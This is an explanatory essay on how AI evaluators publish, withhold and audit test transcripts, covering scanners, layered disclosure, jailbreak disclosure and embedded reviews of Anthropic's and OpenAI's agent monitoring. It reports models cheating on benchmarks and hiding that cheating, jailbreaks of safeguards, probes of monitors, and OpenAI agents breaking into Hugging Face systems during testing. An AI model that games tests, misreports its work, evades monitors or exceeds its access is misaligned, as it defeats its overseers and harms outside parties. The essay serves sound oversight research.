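As with the 300 hacking attempts, a headline could truthfully use any of the three figures, and a reader can't choose between them without knowing what happened in the flagged attempts. Marking an attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have finished the task honestly, but is correct if it cheated because it was stuck. If the instructions never ruled out the shortcut, the label "cheating" is open to dispute, and METR believes that the exact wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat. Any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as a success in all three calculations, so even 11.3 hours could be too high.

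The purpose of the test matters as well. Some people accept any route to the goal, since an agent that finds an unforeseen one has shown real ability. Someone worried about attacks on poorly secured computers might well count extracting hidden source code as a success of a kind. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark exists to predict behaviour elsewhere, and a trick that works on one test setup may fail after a small change to it.

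Even complete transcripts wouldn't settle the matter, because they don't show how an honest attempt would have ended. They would let readers recalculate the results under a different rule, such as discarding only the attempts with unclear instructions. METR deserves credit for publishing all three estimates and for saying that it considers none of them robust. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, it still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

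### Who would read thousands of transcripts?

Critics of publication can fairly say that hardly anyone will read the logs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs contain 2.5 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), far more than a team of volunteers could read. Supporters answer that software called scanners can do most of the reading. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes Inspect Scout, an open-source framework for building scanners, which UK AISI developed with the company Meridian Labs.

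The simplest scanners look for keywords. To count refusals on Cybench, Dubois and colleagues began by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but agents phrased refusals in many other ways. The team then gave a language model each full transcript and definitions of four categories, from an earnest attempt to an outright refusal. The model had to choose a category, explain its choice and cite the messages that supported it.

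Evaluators validate a scanner the way they validate an AI judge, by comparing its answers with human labels, ideally from people who haven't seen those answers. Precision is the share of the scanner's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it flags. The F1 score combines the two, and a perfect score is 1. The refusal scanner achieved an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 transcripts, but that figure calls for some caution because a single researcher supplied the labels, and the paper names GPT-5 as the scanner but credits the score to another model, Sonnet 4. The team also changed its definition of an indirect refusal after reviewing the validation results, then tested the new version on the same sample.

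Scanners do worse on questions that need more judgement. When Kirgis and colleagues asked GPT-5 to find the flawed tasks among the 50 in τ-Bench, it flagged 35. A manual check found 25 flawed tasks, 23 of which GPT-5 had flagged, giving it a precision of 66% and a recall of 92%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33 tasks and missed one flawed task. Both models were useful for deciding what a person should read next, but neither could have replaced manual review.

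False alarms are a bigger problem when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 30 of 10,000 transcripts contain successful cheating, and that a scanner catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will flag 27 transcripts with cheating and about 199 without, so only about one flag in eight will be correct. The scanner still saves a lot of work, because a person can read 226 transcripts but not 10,000. CAISI used a similar method, starting with "overzealous" scanners and having people weed out the false alarms. It also combined several models' results to reduce the effect of any one model's mistakes.

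According to Dubois and colleagues, some scanners start solving the task in the transcript instead of grading it, and others refuse to assess the material or report things that aren't there. Scanners can also overlook details in the middle of a long transcript. Changing the model means validating the whole setup again, and researchers have not yet established how large a validation sample should be.

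Cheating is particularly hard to scan for because a model may not mention it, even in its chain of thought. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that UK AISI tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cyber tasks, and all of them tried to cheat. CyberScoop quotes UK AISI's finding that the models did not reliably report the cheating when asked and often did not reason about it in their chain of thought. A scanner therefore has to judge what a model did, and CAISI's scanner did this more reliably once it had the intended solution for comparison. Outsiders may need those solutions too, but CAISI suggests that benchmark developers share them only on request, since publishing them would give away the answers.

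An AI model used to check another model's evaluation may itself be unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for a specific behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, and that it costs less than running more tests. Their precision figures suggest that the task is still hard. Publishing the logs helps because outsiders can run different scanners on them and investigate where the results disagree. Outsiders can also return to old logs when someone discovers a new kind of shortcut, as CAISI did in its cheating study with transcripts it had collected for other purposes.

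### Would companies refuse to take part?

Most developers let outsiders test unreleased models voluntarily, and they may refuse or share less if they expect every transcript to be published. METR evaluated both GPT-5.6 Sol and an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, under OpenAI's usual terms of confidentiality and prior approval. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the model's raw chain of thought and told METR about internal incidents. METR defends the arrangement because it values developers being able to share technical details in confidence.

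These cases show that OpenAI shares sensitive material under confidentiality, but not what it would have done if METR had insisted on publishing the transcripts. It might have agreed to publish only some of them. The objection is also much weaker for models already on sale, because evaluators can test them without special access. Companies may even help. OpenAI gave free use of its models to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, whose team published all its logs.

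Supporters of publication offer several compromises. CAISI suggests releasing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks, which keeps the rest of the test secret. If evaluators can't release any, CAISI suggests that they publish their settings and explain how they reviewed the transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues expect companies to object over contamination, trade secrets and privacy, and they propose removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators gated access.

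Gated access would probably satisfy more companies, but it loses part of the benefit of publication because whoever controls access chooses who checks the result. The people who assessed the SWE-bench loophole were able to examine it without anyone's permission.

### What evaluators publish today

Most public logs come from public benchmarks. Besides SWE-bench and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the leaderboards for two other tests of software skills, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, have begun to release logs with their scores. Kirgis and colleagues published the transcripts and AI verdicts from their τ-Bench audit. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs are on Hugging Face, where some of its agents had found their answers, so future agents may find the logs too.

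A published log may still be unusable. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists among the open problems whether logs contain enough evidence and whether they keep their meaning when moved between tools.

Government evaluators publish less of the raw record. CAISI illustrated its cheating study with transcript excerpts and charts of the cases it had detected, and its version of CVE-Bench includes private tasks. UK AISI says that its staff manually review transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and that, to the best of their knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in the results they report. This gives readers more assurance than a score alone, but outsiders need the transcripts to check it.

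METR publishes the analysis code and raw data for its time horizons (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Readers can use these to check METR's calculations, but they need the transcript to judge whether a particular attempt was cheating. METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol describes two of the model's tricks but does not offer the transcripts of the flagged attempts.

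## The case for giving each audience a different version

An evaluator who can't publish a transcript can still report what it shows, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Under layered disclosure, evaluators do this systematically, keeping one complete record and preparing separate versions for the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the developer. The Canadian AI Safety Institute describes this approach in the evaluation reporting guidance that ISED published.

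### Openness by default, with exceptions

ISED wants evaluators to be as open as they can and to decide deliberately what to hold back. At minimum, they should state the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflicts of interest. They can report all of this for a test about chemical weapons without publishing any of its questions.

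The guidance lists three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold. One is test questions and answers that are themselves dangerous, since a test of weapons knowledge has to contain some of that knowledge. ISED would let vetted recipients see them if they have a legitimate need. Everyone else would get an account of how the evaluator created and checked the questions, metadata such as their number and subjects, and perhaps synthetic examples (invented questions that resemble the real ones).

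Records of attacks on a model's safeguards are also sensitive, because a full record shows readers how to jailbreak the model, which means getting it to give answers that its safeguards should block. ISED suggests sending the attack method securely to the developer or a government institute and giving the public a description too general to reveal it. Evaluators also have to consider what readers could infer, since just naming the one type of request that got through might show an attacker where to look.

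Other test items are harmless to read but vulnerable to contamination. ISED proposes keeping part of each test set private and comparing the model's scores on the public and private parts. A much higher score on the public part suggests that the model was trained on it. The private part has to be large, because a developer can use the public items to generate similar ones and train on those, which could raise both scores. Evaluators still disagree about how large it should be.

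Of the three audiences, the developer needs the most detail about a jailbreak, which it has to fix, but the least about test answers, because it could train on them and contaminate the test. SecureBio, an independent evaluator that tests models for biological risks, shares one set of tasks with nobody and withholds the solutions to its other private tests from the companies whose models it assesses. Those companies get overall scores, so they can't tune a model to particular tasks. Giving them only overall scores conflicts with the advice in CAISI's draft to consider reporting a result for each item, but a trusted body could receive the item results instead.

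### Where developers and institutes start

Developers start from the opposite default. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving outside assessors "only the minimum information necessary", and only after they have shown they can protect it. This recommendation covers what a developer gives an evaluator, while the Canadian position, set out by ISED, covers what the evaluator passes on, so the two conflict less than they seem to. Still, an evaluator who never saw the developer's internal results can't include them in any version. In August 2025 the forum listed protocols for sharing findings as work its members had yet to do.

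UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Canadian guidance as a case for "maximum transparency" balanced by "selective disclosure". To some extent, UK AISI already shares different amounts of detail with different audiences. It publishes findings but not most of the transcripts behind them, and it works directly with developers. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits testing by UK AISI and its American counterpart, which covered safeguards against biological misuse, with concrete improvements to the company's systems. A developer can't repair a safeguard from a headline score, so OpenAI presumably received more detail than the public did.

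### A reporting standard for chemical and biological tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) offers developers a checklist for the public version. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and wrote 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. The criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the test was built and graded, how the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability, the scores, the human or other baseline, and how the results are interpreted. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting it completely.

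One criterion calls for at least one sample question and answer from each test. McCaslin and colleagues show how to do this safely. They keep the structure of their sample question but black out the names of the pathogen and the trait. Their sample answer gives only the number of missing steps and their approximate length, and a note places the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty. Readers learn that the test requires long, detailed laboratory procedures without seeing the procedures themselves.

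Some details are too sensitive even for this treatment. The developer can show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, which confirms in the published report that it has seen them and states its conclusions. The developer loses no points for omissions backed by such a statement.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It combined some criteria, for a total of 23. At least one report met 16 of them at least partly, but no single test came close. The best-reported test for o3 met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and the best-reported test for Gemini met 5 of 19.

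Two examples from Reed and colleagues show how much a harmless detail can matter. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When they added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report would have missed this improvement. OpenAI couldn't have followed SecureBio's recommended format, which had not been published when OpenAI released the report.

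No report met the other seven criteria. None included a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that security concerns may explain the missing sample questions, and that security or commercial concerns may explain the incomplete accounts of testing. Secrecy is a poor reason to omit what evidence would have changed the conclusion, and it doesn't explain why one company left out human scores that its competitors published. The sample is small and old, and the researchers have the impression that reports have become more detailed. Even so, the public versions could have included much of what was missing without helping anyone build a weapon.

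### From classification to revocation

Neither ISED nor the Frontier Model Forum describes how to run controlled access from day to day. Hospitals and banks face a similar problem with their records, and evaluators can borrow a sequence of steps from ordinary information security. In the 300-attempt example, they would apply it to the six transcripts that expose a weakness in the model's safeguards.

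1. Classify the finding. The evaluator labels each file with the harm its release could do and the reason for secrecy. The six transcripts get the strictest label, while the table of scores may need none.
2. Name an owner. One person rules on requests for the file and answers for mistakes. Without an owner, a request goes to whichever colleague happens to have a copy.
3. Decide who needs it. Applicants say what they intend to do with the file, and the owner considers whether a less sensitive version would serve.
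4. Vet the recipient. The owner checks the applicant's identity, employer, conflicts of interest and security arrangements.
5. Grant access for a limited time. The recipient might get 14 days to read the transcripts on the evaluator's own system, with copying switched off.
6. Log each viewing. The system records who opened which file, when, and what they did with it.
7. Review and revoke. The owner regularly removes permissions that people no longer need, looks into unusual activity and reconsiders the label. Once the developer has fixed the weakness, a looser one may do.

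Large organisations simplify these decisions with role-based access, which attaches permissions to a job instead of a person. An engineer who leaves the safeguards team loses the role and its permissions. Under the rule of least privilege, each role gets only the access its work requires. A statistician checking the 30% success rate needs the table of 300 scores but no transcripts. Someone checking the scoring correction needs the 30 altered attempts and the scoring code, and an engineer repairing the safeguard needs the six transcripts.

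Applying least privilege as strictly as possible would undermine the review, because outsiders often find faults that nobody asked them to look for, as the users of SWE-bench did. A reviewer who can open only the 30 altered attempts will never find a real break-in among the 180 recorded failures. At least one independent reader should therefore have access to the whole record.

The owner can revoke someone's access but can't retrieve a downloaded copy or a photograph of the screen. For the most sensitive files, vetting recipients matters more than setting an expiry date, because a leak may do its harm within hours.

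### Telling the developer about a weakness

Software security has a well-established process for handling flaws, called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it, keeps quiet for an agreed period (the embargo) and then publishes. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has acted as go-between since 1988, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). CERT/CC takes reports, arranges fixes with the affected vendors and publishes an advisory when the fixes are out.

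AI has no settled equivalent to the rules of software testing. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) recounts a 2024 workshop at which Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind contrasted those rules with his own routine for AI flaws, which was to write a paper and post it online. He also found it unclear whom to tell when a flaw affects both a model's developer and the companies that build products on the model.

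The developer should normally hear about a finding first, because it is usually the only party that can repair the safeguard. An independent researcher, unlike an evaluator under contract, may not know whom to contact. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request, and received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers. In his experience, companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is and set their own timetable for fixing it. Their accounts are not neutral, since both men look for jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from better reporting channels, but the programme rules they quote are easier to check.

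Under the older software norm, developers get a few months to fix a flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a limited embargo for AI too, but they don't propose a number of days, and a single number would be hard to defend. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both statements could be true of different flaws. A developer may also block one wording and leave another open, so the evaluator should retest the model before anyone calls the weakness fixed. If the developer has released the model for download, it can't recall the copies, and some users will still have the vulnerable version when the embargo ends.

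Other developers may also need a warning, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. Researchers who want to tell everyone affected may have to contact a dozen organisations and spend a day or more filling in forms, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Confidentiality agreements can also hinder such warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether the terms allow participants to warn a second company. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 explicitly allows this, requires no confidentiality agreement and lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. When OpenAI finds flaws in other companies' software, it follows its *Outbound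 coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Nine allow public disclosure, eight coordinate with other organisations and three accept anonymous reports. Their forms range from seven fields to 53. The team also built a tool, likewise called FLARE-AI, that requires only six answers and produces one report for the user to send to several developers, coordinators and databases. When it launched in July 2026, the tool was still a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organisations. Users can send reports to CERT/CC, whose staff will review them and, where warranted, contact the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Staff can also assign a flaw a number in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities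 and Exposures (CVE), giving it a shared reference.

Sending one report to a dozen recipients is hard to reconcile with the principle of least privilege, since each recipient is another possible source of a leak. A coordinator could reduce the risk by first testing a jailbreak on other companies' public models, then sending the method only to the companies whose models are vulnerable to it.

The public would receive information last. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix, or when the embargo runs out if there is no fix. Harmful outputs and full prompts would stay confidential. They also want a central body to publish how many jailbreaks researchers find in each model, how serious they are and how long the developer takes to fix them. A fixed end date for the embargo matters because a developer that controls the date can postpone publication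 indefinitely. An evaluator whose contract requires the developer's approval for every publication can't promise the public a date.

### Three versions of one finding

In the 300-attempt example, the public version could read as follows.

> We gave the model 100 hacking tasks and three attempts at each, with its safeguards on. It broke into its target in 90 of 300 attempts (30%). Our scoring program had reported 120 successes, but a reviewer found that 30 were false, so we counted those as failures. Six other attempts exposed a weakness in the safeguards. We have told the developer and are withholding those six transcripts for now. A government institute has read them and agrees that the weakness is real. Even if all six scores were wrong, the success rate would change by no more than two percentage points.

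The evaluator would attach the protocol, the model version, the settings and a table of the 300 scores. The table should identify tasks by number and leave out the column that flags the six attempts, because readers might use it to work out which kind of request got through. Attackers learn little from hearing that some weakness exists, because researchers regularly find ways around safeguards. After the embargo, the evaluator can add a general description of the weakness and say whether the fix held.

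The government institute, as the trusted body, would receive a fuller account and some questions.

> You can read the complete log on our system for 30 days, including the scoring code and the reason for each of the 30 corrections. Please check whether the six flagged transcripts support our description of the weakness and whether you agree with our severity rating. Our reviewer read only the 120 recorded successes, so please also sample the 180 recorded failures. We have not tried the method on other developers' models.

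The developer's version would concentrate on the repair.

> Six attempts got past the safeguards on the model version named below. We attach the six transcripts, the safeguard settings, the request identifiers and steps to reproduce the result. Please confirm receipt within three working days and tell us when you expect to have a fix. We will retest it. We plan to publish a general description of the weakness after the fix or in 90 days, whichever comes first. We are keeping the other 294 transcripts and the answers to the tasks.

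The time limits are illustrative. The six transcripts in the developer's version also reveal the wording of up to six test tasks, so the evaluator should either retire those tasks or cut the transcripts down to the exchanges in which the safeguard failed.

All three versions should carry the identifier of the same underlying log. Otherwise, an evaluator could tell the developer that a weakness is severe and the public that it is minor. The government institute can catch this if it receives the other two versions as well as the log.

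### Who decides what is sensitive

ISED leaves this decision to the evaluator. McCaslin and colleagues leave it to the developer that writes the report, subject to an outside attestation. The evaluator may be tempted to withhold too much to hide a mistake, and the developer may be tempted to do so to hide an embarrassing result.

SecureBio's stricter rule is to withhold biological information if it appears in the BioTIER refusal set, an outside reference for requests that models should refuse, or if consultation with academics, civil society and governments supports withholding it. Developers may flag confidential business information for removal, but they cannot cut a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also tells readers whether its redactions materially affect the conclusions. This is the best of the three arrangements because it separates safety from commercial secrecy and tests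 at least some safety claims against a standard that neither party wrote for the evaluation. Someone must still settle disputes over particular cuts.

Other fields have less to build on. Anthropic has published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome it but want a standard that no single company controls. They say that developers now grade the jailbreaks outsiders report, often against criteria the outsiders can't see, and that a developer that boasts about its safeguards has a motive to rate those jailbreaks as less severe.

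Someone also has to decide who counts as trusted. ISED gives the members of the international network as examples, and the Canadian institute is one of them. Government institutes are a sensible choice because they have no competing model to sell. But university researchers and ordinary users found many of the known faults in public benchmarks, and a list limited to governments would exclude them.

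### What the public version can conceal

A developer can follow the STREAM standard faithfully and still report a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this. They grade the reporting and rely on readers to spot a weak evaluation from the details. When a report withholds those details, readers depend on the outside body that saw them. If that body writes only "We confirm that the testers followed good practice", readers can't tell whether it checked every question or read a two-page summary. A useful attestation would include how many questions the body's staff read, who chose them, and whether the body had helped to run the test.

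Metadata can give readers some of the information that redaction removes. Readers can work out how precise a score is if they know the number of questions. By ISED's calculation, 83 correct answers out of 100 give a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge. A similar score on that test, 27 correct answers, would give a wider interval of about 66% to 91%. Human scores show how hard a test is, and a description of the question writers shows whether they knew the subject. Reed and colleagues still couldn't tell from Anthropic's description whether the 33 questions required a model to recall facts or to plan.

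A sample question can help readers understand an evaluation, but it won't show whether the answer key is right. Metadata wouldn't have exposed the flawed tasks in τ-Bench Airline either. Synthetic examples are weaker evidence than redacted real ones, because the evaluator writes them for display and they may not have the real questions' faults. Real examples can also mislead if the evaluator picks the best ones, which is why McCaslin and colleagues want evaluators to report whether an example is representative.

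Having a trusted body check a random sample of questions is a better safeguard than publishing a single redacted one. Suppose that 10 of a test's 100 questions have wrong answers. If the body checks the answers to 20 questions chosen at random, its sample has about a 90% chance of including at least one wrong answer. A single question published at random would have only a 10% chance of being faulty, and redaction might remove the part that shows the mistake.

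## The case for examining records inside the company

A trusted body needs access to all 100 questions to check a random sample of 20. When the developer holds the records, it also decides what to hand over. Supporters of embedded assessment would instead have outside evaluators examine the records inside the company.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders should use nonpublic information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. They think publication alone isn't enough, because many details of a company's safety work are legitimately confidential and experts have to interpret them. A company that published the rules its monitors follow would help people evade those monitors. Expertise matters too, since even two specialist teams disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench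 Airline.

Companies already show sensitive files to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the hackers they hire to test their security. Investors rely on auditors who have seen a company's invoices, which few investors see themselves.

Publishing logs still makes sense for a public benchmark run on a model already on sale, because the transcripts contain few secrets and anyone can usefully read them. The case for examining internal records applies to evidence that outside tests don't produce, such as what AI agents do inside the company, how well it guards its models against theft, and how it decides that a model is safe to use. A developer could pass every test of its finished product while an unreleased model worked in-house with little supervision. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, the mistake of judging a whole company by one part of it. Some contributors to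 their paper work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to get auditing work from the proposal, so readers should allow for their interest in it.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far a reader can rely on the auditor's conclusion. The similarly named access levels, AL1 to AL3, describe what a developer provides.

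AAL-1 matches the best of current practice. Auditors at the lower end of the scale rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they need more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to start at AAL-1 and those with the most advanced models to reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors assume still less, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons.

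Suppose a developer ran the hacking exercise itself and reported 60 successes in 200 attempts. An auditor near the bottom of the scale would count the successes in the logs the developer supplied. An auditor further up would search the developer's storage and find the 30 crashed attempts the developer had left out. An auditor at the top would also have to rule out that someone had altered the logs or tested a weaker model than the one named.

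Besides test logs, the evidence could include the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff, depending on the scope and level of the audit. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive items on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could summarise information that no auditor may see. That would be a weak substitute, because the auditor would have to trust the model's reading, which could be wrong. In the τ-Bench audit, for example, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 sound tasks.

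Audit conclusions can go out of date within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. Each conclusion should therefore state the assumptions behind it and expire when any of them stops being true. A finding that "the monitors cover all coding agents", for example, would expire on the day the company introduced a new kind of agent.

### What an evaluator inside can examine

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving evaluators the same access as employees who do comparable work, such as internal risk assessors or senior researchers on model alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends). The developer would grant requests for further information by default and give the evaluator a specific reason for any refusal.

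The documents would include transcripts of the developer's own evaluations, logs of agents working inside the company, incident reports, board minutes, unredacted versions of published model reports, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. An evaluator can use them to check whether a claim in a system card matches the test behind it. For example, the transcripts would make it obvious if a developer had reported a high detection rate for its monitors after testing them only against weak attacks.

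Evaluators would also work directly with live systems, including monitors, training environments and unreleased models. A copy built for remote testers may differ from the system the company uses, and it needs constant updating. However, a mock attack on the live system can set off alarms or interrupt someone's work.

Interviews, meetings and internal messages can provide information missing from the formal records. In the 300-attempt example, the log shows that the reviewer read only the 120 recorded successes. The reviewer could explain whether this was deliberate or due to a lack of time. Staff may also mention worries they haven't raised with management, although some will say less when an outsider is in the room.

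Charnock and colleagues recommend using all three sources because each can expose gaps in the others. An evaluator who hears about an incident in a meeting can look for it in the incident log. If it isn't there, the log is incomplete, which the evaluator could not have discovered by reading the log alone.

Developers have legal reasons to hesitate before sharing documents in particular. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach, and a developer may fear being ordered to produce board minutes it has shown to an evaluator.

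### Records that stay in the building

Remote access exposes passwords and model connections to the internet, and an evaluator's own security may be weaker than the developer's. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but losing a key to an unreleased model with its safeguards off would be far more serious.

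When evaluators work on site, the developer can give them company-managed laptops, limit their permissions to what the assessment needs, escort them and log their activity. The agreement can forbid offsite copies, set rules for keeping and deleting notes, and require the developer's lawyers to review the notes or a third party to hold them. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work under similar conditions, in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. In patent cases, lawyers let the other side's experts read source code on a secured computer, log each visit and allow no copies.

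Charnock and colleagues also propose a cooling-off period before an evaluator can join a rival developer. This might make evaluators less likely to leak trade secrets than employees who can move straight to a competitor.

These controls make it easier for a developer to grant generous access, and activity logging supplies the access history that most guidance on evaluation records neglects. They also give the developer considerable power. A company that watches which files an evaluator opens can tell what the evaluator suspects. If it also holds the evaluator's notes, the evaluator may be unable to consult them when someone disputes a finding a year later. Charnock and colleagues accept that too much control over notes and records would damage an assessment's independence. A reasonable compromise would be to let the developer's security staff, but not the teams under review, see the activity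 log, and to have a third party hold the evaluator's notes.

### Four grades of public disclosure

However much evaluators see, the public depends on what they may publish. Charnock and colleagues distinguish four grades.

| Grade | What the public learns | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that a review took place | Nothing |
| Statement | The developer's name, the purpose and the dates | That somebody carried out a review |
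| Summary report | Also the scope, access, main findings, limits and recommendations | Whether the review covered the important questions, and whether the developer acts on the advice |
| Detailed report | Also the methods, specific findings, supporting evidence and open questions | Whether the conclusions follow from the evidence described |

People could mistake a bare statement that a developer took part in an evaluation for a clean result. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, and a published response in which the developer says which recommendations it will adopt and when.

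They also mention an exit clause, under which a developer could block the findings but would still have to disclose the purpose and dates of the review. This might persuade a nervous company to take part. But readers wouldn't know whether a missing report meant a damaging result or a dispute over trade secrets. A company that wants credit for outside scrutiny shouldn't have such a clause.

Even a detailed report only describes the records. A reader can tell when a conclusion goes beyond the evidence described, but can't check the description against the transcripts.

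### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

The first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems took place in March 2026. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and restrain AI agents inside the company. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave him substantial access to internal systems and information, and its staff answered his questions throughout.

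Rein found several previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them, including one within a day of its discovery. None severely undermined the main claims in the company's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, the model then in use. Rein judged that Anthropic's monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but was much less likely to catch any particular attack. He also suspected that at least 5 to 20 basic weaknesses remained.

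Rein thought many of the weaknesses were easy to guess, but many others were far from obvious without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems. A capable outsider might have suspected some of them but would still have needed access to the systems to confirm them. The less obvious weaknesses are good evidence for working inside the company.

The exercise produced a 26-page report, transcripts of agents making covert attacks, and a small set of test questions. Anthropic received the whole report, and some METR staff received a redacted version. The public at first got only a short notice with a few headline findings. In May 2026, METR added much more detail in an appendix to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which also covers Google, Meta and OpenAI.

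One of the May results shows how much an outsider can check. Rein collected 16 good and 16 bad ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls and asked AI agents to tell them apart. The best agent scored 59%, while a human researcher in the field scored about 90% on 12 of the questions. With 32 questions, 59% means 19 correct answers, and a model guessing at random would do at least that well about 19% of the time. The human's score means 11 of 12 correct, which a guesser would reach about once in 315 tries. The published numbers therefore support METR's conclusion that the agents did little better than chance and the human did much better.

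A person made the answer key by judging which ideas were good, and METR published only a few examples, so outsiders can't tell whether another expert would have sorted the ideas differently. They also can't check the estimate of 5 to 20 remaining weaknesses or confirm that Anthropic's fixes work. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, none of the companies' redactions removed information important to its conclusions, but readers can't verify that.

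### A similar test at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a comparable exercise between July 21 and August 11. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI accompanied the researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October.

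The researchers also estimated that OpenAI's monitoring system could cover only 75% to 94% of the work done by internal AI agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic. Charnock and colleagues cite that figure but warn that high coverage of one category of activity can hide gaps in another.

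The two figures may describe different traffic or different dates, so they don't show that OpenAI's figure is false. An outsider with only OpenAI's figure would have had no reason to suspect that a quarter of some traffic might be unmonitored. Someone with the monitoring records could find out which traffic each figure left out, and this is the best argument in either exercise for letting evaluators examine the company's records.

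### What the companies promised, and what followed

The companies made their commitments in September, two months after OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face during testing. METR and Redwood investigated the break-in over six days at OpenAI's offices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators and promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk assessors. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed support in general terms.

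METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. The October 20 review covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, and the November 5 review covers the risks of automating AI research. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, so these two reviews alone don't show what Amodei's commitment has changed.

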